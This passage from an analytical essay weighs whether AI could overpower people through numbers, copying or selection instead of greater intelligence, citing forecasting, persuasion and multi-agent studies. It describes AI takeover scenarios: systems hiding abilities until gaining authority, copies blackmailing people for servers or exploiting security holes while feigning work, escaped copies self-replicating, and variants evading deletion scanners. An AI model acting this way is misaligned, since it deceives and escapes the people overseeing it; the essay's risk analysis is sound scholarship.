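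On this view, it is a mistake to compare an AI with an unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense of the word, than "people acting with the help of AI", since people are unusually good at making other intelligences part of their own. Grace made much the same argument three years earlier. She wrote that an AI artist would work far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator.

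Grace also asks what advantages an AI acting for itself would still have over a person with an equally capable tool. Developers might be unable to build the tool without also producing an agent. An agent can also fit every step to the final goal, while a tool has information only about its own part of the job. Finally, using an ability in one's own mind is easier than reaching for a device. Somebody who multiplies quickly in their head will compare prices better in a supermarket, but they have almost no advantage when buying a house, because anyone making a decision that large will use a calculator. Grace therefore expects the agent's advantage to be greatest in brief, fast tasks and possibly small in large ones, such as advanced science.

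How long this remains true depends on what the person contributes. An architect who uses AI to draw up plans can tell it that the client hates stairs. But a grandmaster who overrules a modern chess engine usually picks a worse move. If the person only approves or rejects the machine's choices, the team performs no better than the machine alone and is much slower, though the power to reject a choice still matters for control.

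The comparison also assumes that the AI is helping. Narayanan and Kapoor's pairing of people with AI is powerful only while the AI does what those people want, and the usual worry about a takeover is that it won't. The contest would then be between some AI systems and people with whatever other systems still obey them. Which side is stronger would depend on how many systems people had kept under control, and the comparison assumes they had kept nearly all of them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes a different step, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

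### Trust, pay and room for improvement

An AI that performs as well as a human employee may still be worth less to an employer. Grace points out that nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave in a given case. An employer who can't check this has to allow for things going wrong, and may prefer a person with simpler tools. Grace thinks this would put employers off AI only where its advantage was small.

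Distrust might not last, either. Most people don't understand the software that moves their salary between banks, but they rely on it because it has worked for years. An AI could build up the same kind of record, even if it was behaving well only until it had enough authority to stop, like the one in Bostrom's scenario that hides its abilities from its programmers.

Payment is another obstacle. A person who is good at a job gets a salary and can save it, but the money an AI earns normally goes to its owner. In Grace's example, an AI that writes advertisements gains influence of its own only if it can slip something that serves its own goals into the text while still satisfying the client. Under this arrangement, better AI would make its owners more powerful long before it made any AI system powerful.

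Grace uses the word "headroom" for how much better than people anyone could be at a task. She reckons that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. Weather is chaotic, so even a very intelligent forecaster probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people can. There is more headroom in work where thinking time is the main delay, and in contests, where being slightly better than the opponent is enough to win. Grace guesses that AI has a lot of headroom overall. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that it has much less. They expect few tasks to resemble chess, where human limits were so severe that computers far surpassed people. They think trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on forecasting and persuasion.

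Grace's most general doubt is about how much of an advantage intelligence gives. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems may start with little of any of them. Suppose that Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more of everything else. The usual argument implies that Charlotte will eventually have more control, and Grace knows of no reason to believe this. One possible reason is compound growth. If David starts with ten times Charlotte's resources, but hers grow by 10% a year and his by 5%, she will overtake him in about 50 years. But in that time David could tax her, outlaw her business or copy her methods.

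### Intelligence and success among people

The best evidence on how far intelligence brings people success comes from Sweden, which for decades tested the cognitive ability of nearly all young men for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) linked the scores of about 59,000 men to their later earnings. Higher earners had higher scores across most of the income range, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one person in six exceeds. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

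Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) studied more than a million Swedish men in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a measure that combined it with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability. These scores are good but not rare, since for every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits.

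*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish councillors and members of parliament were on average smarter than the people they represented and rated higher for leadership, even after allowing for family background. Grace similarly describes elected representatives as a group whose scores are shifted slightly upwards. She also reports an estimate that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn only around $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

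Intelligence evidently helps people enter the group from which societies choose their leaders and top earners, but it has less effect on who in that group gets to the top. This is limited evidence about AI, because income isn't power and many clever people never seek power. A doctor who scored higher than the prime minister on an intelligence test, for example, wasn't competing for the prime minister's job. An AI that did want power would apply its intelligence to a problem that most intelligent people ignore.

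Defenders of the view that intelligence brings power usually reply that people are all nearly equal in intelligence, so small differences in luck or family matter more than small differences in intelligence. Similarly, height predicts little about which professional basketball players are best, because almost all of them are very tall, but it strongly affects who becomes a professional. By the same reasoning, a weak correlation between intelligence and power among people would be little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

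Grace answers that the human range isn't so narrow. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above their opponent should score about ten times as much. She puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points. The difference between an amateur and someone moving at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, though she took these figures from guesses on a chess forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Chess is only one skill, but it shows that people can differ greatly at a mental task.

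Her answer doesn't fully refute the reply. The Swedish tests included nobody who could do a year's thinking in an afternoon, so the plateau among top earners might continue for much more intelligent minds or might end abruptly. The studies do show that more intelligence doesn't bring ever greater rewards within the range anyone has measured. Anyone who expects that to change above the human range needs other evidence.

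### Forecasting against trained people

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that would test how much room AI has to improve on human performance. The first is that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think this applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. The second is the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". An AI that only equals trained people wouldn't refute either prediction, and an AI that changes people's opinions without getting them to act wouldn't refute the second.

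The closest match to the forecasting prediction is a regular contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to show that they were really better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Even in summer 2026, four of the professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing about 12 points behind the professionals.

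AI systems have done better in open competitions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

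Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, are a tougher standard. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entries on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared current AI with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark doesn't capture the benefit of superforecasters working in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection about teams is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

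The forecasting prediction has held so far, but the professionals' lead has almost vanished in little more than a year. The prediction will fail soon if the bots keep improving, but if they stop at about their current level, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence that chance limits everyone alike. The bots may take longer to catch up on harder kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

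AI can still have a large practical advantage when its forecasts are only as accurate as those of humans. Hindustan Times notes that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. A government that consults superforecasters a few times a year could consult an AI about every decision, though somebody in the government would still have to act on the answers.

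### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

AI is now clearly more persuasive than trained people, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

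| Human persuaders | Number | Change in views compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It helped a little at most. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers think the AI usually wins by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed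 version. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from fast writing and recall, with little sign that it understood its listeners better than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

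None of this refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and their essay had discounted tests in which people give a small bonus to charity, since people often do that willingly. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't send AI-written replies. A canvasser who could send them would presumably have done about as well as the AI. But the reasoning behind the prediction now looks weaker, because if trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, the AI shouldn't have been able to beat world champions by writing faster.

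Getting someone to act against their own interests might also require deception. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An AI might therefore deceive people easily, though no experiment has tested whether it could get them to do something that seriously harmed them.

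When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Persuading people who haven't agreed to a debate is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey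 experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election if it occurred across all voters and in the same direction.

Reaching voters has proved difficult. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 voters texted. Tadepalli also observes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and many other things can make polls wrong.

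An AI company doesn't have to get people's attention this way, because people bring their own questions to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the most persuasive models, the companies that control those models could still tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

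## The view that numbers and resources can stand in for greater intelligence

An AI no more persuasive than a good canvasser could reach more voters than all the canvassers in a country, because its owner could run a million copies at once. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applies similar reasoning to a conflict between AI and humanity in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He repeats Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could defeat people, then argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also win if they outnumbered people and gathered more resources.

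Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He leaves aside why AI systems would attack and assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would have good reason to worry about such people even if none of them was smarter than a good engineer on Earth.

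### How many copies one developer could run

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it for a day. When training ends, the developer still has the hardware and can use it to run copies:

$$\text{copies running for a year} = \frac{\text{training computation}}{\text{computation per second per copy} \times \text{seconds in a year}}$$

Karnofsky adapts his figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ of them per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

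$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

That is about 320 million copies, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. The result falls in proportion if each copy costs more to run.

| Computation per second per copy | Copies running for a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's figure) | 320 million | About 6% of the world's working-age population |
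| 10¹⁵ (ten times more) | 32 million | More than ten times the US armed forces, including reserves |
| 10¹⁶ (a hundred times more) | 3.2 million | Somewhat more than the US armed forces, including reserves |

Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is ten times Karnofsky's, though he notes that her central assumptions taken together would give even more copies. If each copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumes, the developer would still have a larger workforce than any company, but it would be less than a thousandth of the world's workers. The copies would then have to multiply to outnumber people. Karnofsky expects them to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

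The size of the training run matters just as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, that would be enough for only about 160,000 copies. But Epoch also finds that training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030.

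### The hardware of 2026

Karnofsky wrote before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and so cost more to run. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost roughly $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level AI cost that much, its developer could afford few copies. But it might not stay expensive for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost $30 in less than two years.

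AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need a lot of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the text that agents process on one large platform is text they have already seen. Rereading it takes little new computation, but the hardware has to keep it in memory, and Karnofsky's formula has no term for memory.

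*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) takes memory into account and estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, if each copy needed ten times as much capacity, Karnofsky's scenario would be delayed by only about 18 months. The Russian technology site iXBT gives more details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch modelled agents that each keep about 262,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, in memory. It checked the model against a real system and found that Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half the predicted output. Epoch expects growth to slow. In its model, a GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

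Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run an AI looks realistic for an efficient model on new hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 sustained 57.5 coding agents at once in a benchmark, compared with 1.4 for an H200. A GB300 can perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so each agent could use at most roughly 9 × 10¹³, just under Karnofsky's figure.

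The best models cost much more to run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that all the AI chips manufacturers can build from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of memory, could run 33 to 171 million agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. A top agent therefore needs about 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent. If DeepSeek's running cost is close to Karnofsky's figure, his calculation would give about 5 to 30 million copies of a top model.

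These agents would work nights and weekends, so Li and Bye equate the hours worked by the top-tier ones with those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, but they don't equate the quality of the work. Their total is similar to Karnofsky's, but it covers the whole world's new hardware, while his covers what one developer could run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025.

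### What copies add beyond a headcount

A million copies of one AI would have advantages that a million human recruits lack. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes an imagined company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Google could copy its best engineer a million times, including the judgement that took decades to acquire. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project. The company could spread the cost of training across all the copies, so it could afford to give them much deeper expertise than it could give one employee.

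Patel expects the biggest change in management. A human chief executive can't read every proposed change to a company's software or sit in on every negotiation, so thousands of middle managers pass information up and instructions down. Some misunderstand the instructions, and others put their own careers first. Copies of an AI chief executive could do all the managers' jobs and would want what the original wanted. A central AI could also absorb what every copy learned, through summaries, exchanges of internal representations or direct changes to its parameters, whereas a new human employee may need years to learn what a retiring colleague knew.

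An AI's owner can often use the same hardware to run fewer copies faster, which helps with work that has to happen in sequence. For example, if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, extra copies can't begin the tenth step until the ninth is finished.

Companies can already copy a model and run many instances of it, but the merging Patel describes is much more speculative. He gives a 25% chance that his description is roughly right. He also doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because internal plans become unrealistic unless profits and losses correct them. The copies might have no conflicts with their managers, but he expects a worse conflict between AI executives who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing.

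### How well large teams of agents work together

The most impressive result from a large team of agents so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that the smooth flow of a fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. One agent would have needed a century to work that many hours. The agents sent about 270 messages each and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so they did most of their thinking alone.

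In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) objects that the number of agents in this run doesn't show how much the later thousands contributed. He argues that more agents finish work faster but do much less to make a system capable of harder work. Doubling the results takes four times as many agents if results grow as the square root of the number of agents, and 1,024 times as many if they grow as the tenth root. Naam thinks the returns on hard problems may be weaker still, though he admits the data are limited, and his projections to a billion agents go far beyond any experiment.

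One cause of diminishing returns is repeated work. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper's worth of knowledge. Another cause is work that nobody can divide. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that when agents had their tasks assigned in advance, their gains in efficiency broadly followed the laws that apply to linked computers. The best known of these, Amdahl's law, gives the speed-up from N workers when a share p of the job can run in parallel:

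$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, a hundred agents finish it about 17 times faster than one agent, and a million only 20 times faster.

Agents do worse when they have to combine what they know. *Silo-Bench* (2026) split the information needed for each task among a team of agents and compared the team's success with that of a single agent that had all the information. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 or more never succeeded, although their answers were 8% to 16% correct. They had collected some of the facts but couldn't put them together. On the easiest tasks, teams of 100 still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

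Larger groups can also split into factions. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, describes an experiment by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of about 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

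Greater ability doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves. Going from 10 agents to 20 generally raised the total output of competent models but reduced efficiency per agent for every model tested. With 20 agents, OpenAI's o3 had an efficiency of 18%, while the smaller o3-mini reached 47%. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) likewise found that larger models didn't consistently coordinate better. Its agents scored only about 6% overall. In one kind of task, which required agents to gather materials, develop technology, meet at a site and build something at the same moment, the best model earned 7% of the available reward and no other earned more than 2%.

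Many of these experiments used models that were no longer the best by late 2026, and people also get in each other's way in large groups. Still, a takeover would differ from the Navier–Stokes run. Mathematicians can try many approaches separately, and a computer can check whether a finished proof is correct. A takeover would resemble the tasks on which teams have done worst, because agents would have to pool scattered information, keep it secret and act at the right moment, with no way to check the plan beforehand.

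### What could stop the copies from acting together

Copies of one model tend to share its errors. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If all 101 make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60% of the time. An opponent who found a trick that fooled one copy could also use it on the rest. Developers can reduce the problem by giving copies different training, tools and information, but the more the copies differ, the less reason there is to expect them to agree about what to do. An external check such as a proof checker also helps, because it catches an error however many copies make it.

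Copies of an AI might not agree with each other. Two copies that work for rival companies may pursue opposite goals, and if each copy wants to keep itself running, they will compete for servers. People who hope for a balance of power go further and expect AI systems belonging to different companies and governments to restrain each other. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate against us. His reply is true, but it assumes the cooperation that the objection questions. The better reply is that identical training makes shared aims likely, including aims that nobody intended.

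Systems from different developers have less in common. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent that settled on an arbitrary convention coordinated poorly with others that didn't share it. AI systems that were conspiring could overcome this by talking beforehand, but that would give people messages to intercept.

Karnofsky agrees that dependence on other people's hardware would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of copies to find somewhere safe from shutdown. The copies could persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or exploit security holes in a company's systems and appear to still be doing their jobs. From such a headquarters, they could seek money, allies and weapons much as Bostrom's superintelligence would.

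How easy this would be depends partly on electricity. In the benchmark that Wccftech reports, GB300 systems could support about 61,000 agents per megawatt. A million efficient agents would therefore need about 16 megawatts, which a human ally could plausibly rent. Karnofsky's 320 million would need more than 5,000 megawatts, several times the power of the largest AI data centres, so a force that large would have to keep working openly for its owners until it was ready to act. Karnofsky expects this, and compares the copies to a population before a revolution, which avoids doomed revolts and then rises quickly when it sees a chance to win.

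AI copies working for their owners need paying customers. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new hardware ran agents for paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading companies' revenues kept growing fivefold annually, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The hardware could therefore run far more agents than customers want to pay for. In a survey listed by Epoch AI, one in five US workers said AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But an agent assigned to draft reports can't use the payroll system unless someone grants it access or it breaks in.

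Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger. If people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's hardware, a single escaped copy could rent other hardware through human allies, earn money and make more copies of itself. Its skill at hacking and deception would then matter much more, because the copy would start without the advantage of numbers.

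### Whether a group is more intelligent than its members

Saying that a million human-level AI systems are "no more intelligent" than people treats each copy as a separate mind. We could also count the Navier–Stokes agents as one system, which solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any existing one. If Karnofsky's AI population worked together well enough to meet that description, its victory would be a victory for greater intelligence, unless we count each copy separately, in which case it would be an example of power without greater intelligence.

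Whether the copies amount to one mind depends on how they work together. A million copies that each answer a different customer are not one mind, just as people who learned from the same textbook are not. Patel's firm, in which the copies share one plan and merge everything they learn, is much closer to being one mind. The large teams in *Silo-Bench* fall in between, and on the hardest tasks they were less capable than a single agent with all the information.

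Numbers can make a group more powerful without making it more intelligent. A million copies could watch a million security cameras or try a million passwords without any of them having a new idea. Planning a war is different because somebody has to combine the information. A group that does this better than its best member could with unlimited time is more intelligent than that member. Nobody has published a comparison between the group and a single agent with unlimited time for the Navier–Stokes proof. One agent might have found the same proof after a century alone, in which case the group was faster but not more intelligent. In a conflict, though, a side that needs four days to solve a problem would usually beat one that needs a century.

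We have to use the same unit for both sides when we compare AIs with people. People also act through companies, armies and governments, and they have AI systems too. Karnofsky compares one population with another, so his argument doesn't depend on comparing a million machines with one person. His argument also implies that a developer who tests a single copy, and finds nothing beyond a human expert's ability, has learned little about what ten million copies could do together.

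## The view that self-copying systems could displace people without outthinking them

The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario have to agree on a plan and keep it secret. Some biologists and AI researchers think people could lose out to AI systems that have no such plan. If AI systems could copy themselves, the kinds that spread fastest would become the most common, whether or not any of them aimed to. These systems might end up with computers, electricity and money that people need. They wouldn't have to think better than people to do this, as long as they were good at spreading.

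### Selection without a mind

Natural selection starts with copying. The copies inherit traits from the original, the traits vary, and some variants survive and multiply more than others. According to TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, the biologist Richard Lewontin thought natural selection would take hold in any environment that met a few such conditions, none of which requires genes or living things.

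The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation with everything natural selection requires. Software agents move around a grid, gathering food and water and avoiding hazards. When an agent reproduces, its offspring inherit its neural network with small random changes. Better foragers have more offspring, so the networks that make them better spread without any agent having to understand the process. If offspring didn't inherit their parents' networks, a good forager's advantage would disappear when it died. If the networks never varied, every agent would forage equally well and selection couldn't favor one network over another.

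The same process can produce something that harms a far cleverer organism. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which has five genes and no brain. The virus travels along the nerves to its host's brain, where it often makes the animal aggressive, and it also gets into the saliva, so a bite passes it on. Variants that happened to have these effects infected more animals than variants that didn't. Rabies still kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it hasn't come close to replacing humans, who have used their intelligence to develop a vaccine and have eliminated the disease from dogs in many countries.

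Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales without outwitting them. People brought the greys to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century. Greys get more food out of broadleaf woodland than reds do, and they carry a virus that kills reds but rarely harms greys. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving robots, similarly argues that robots no cleverer than animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

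### Competition between AI companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this reasoning to the AI industry. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems have a selfish motive. For example, it counts an AI as selfish if it helps to build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for people to understand.

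Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus a few profitable extras, so it will usually earn more and other companies will copy it. Companies will also stop checking work that has needed no correction for months, then give agents control of bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because otherwise they will lose business to companies that do. Eventually AI systems may design their own successors. Selection depends on the number of generations rather than years, and Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes.

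In this argument, AI systems gain power partly because companies give it to them, which doesn't require the systems to be very intelligent. But Hendrycks also expects AI to surpass people in every domain, and his warning that humanity could lose control of its future is about agents more intelligent than humans. He therefore doesn't claim that selection would be enough for AI to displace people without superior intelligence.

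Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a verbal argument, though evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. The objection is fair, because a verbal argument can leave out, for example, how often a law-breaking agent gets caught and how large the fines are, and whether that agent wins depends on both.

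### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* in the journal PNAS. (This Müller isn't the philosopher who wrote with Cannon.) Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The three think such systems could become dangerous well before any AI matches human intelligence. They also think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may be a more important milestone than artificial general intelligence.

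They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which traits to favour and which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever spreads best there becomes common. Their main example of an ecosystem, which Boudry summarises in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is a program called Tierra. Small programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and over many generations they have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races. Tierra runs inside a closed environment, so its parasites have never been able to reach anyone else's computer.

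Much of the paper's warning is about the move from the first scenario to the second. People would try to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission, but any imperfect method would favour the systems that could escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria by killing the rest.

Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and a hundred of them have an inherited change that hides them from a scanner. The scanner deletes 99% of the visible copies and none of the hidden ones. The survivors multiply back to a million, and the scanner runs again. Hidden copies make up about 1% of the population after the first purge, 50% after the second and 99% after the third. A scanner that deleted every copy the first time would have left no survivors to multiply. For this reason, the researchers who make this argument want human control of AI reproduction to be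 absolute, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The argument assumes that some copies already have a heritable way to hide. If none do, an imperfect purge only reduces the number of copies.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because it can inherit acquired traits. An AI agent that learns a better method can save it and pass it to every copy, whereas a weightlifter's children aren't born with larger muscles. AI could also take useful code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. On this account, a language model might predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that provides it.

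The authors aren't confident that people would stay in control even in a breeder scenario. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as milk or meat, which don't affect whether a farmer can keep an animal in a field, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving them or escaping. Unlike the comparison with rabies, this argument depends on AI becoming more intelligent, though the AI would only have to be clever enough to get past its keepers.

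The paper's title refers to Szathmáry's earlier work on major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies. He warns that evolvable AI might replace or dominate people. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes a different transition, in which people and their AI devices evolve as one unit. Parents would copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices, so selection would act on the pair. People wouldn't disappear, but it would be harder to say who was in control.

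### Domesticated or feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They argue that AI resembles a domesticated species more than a wild one, because people control its reproduction. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and chose what it should be like. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

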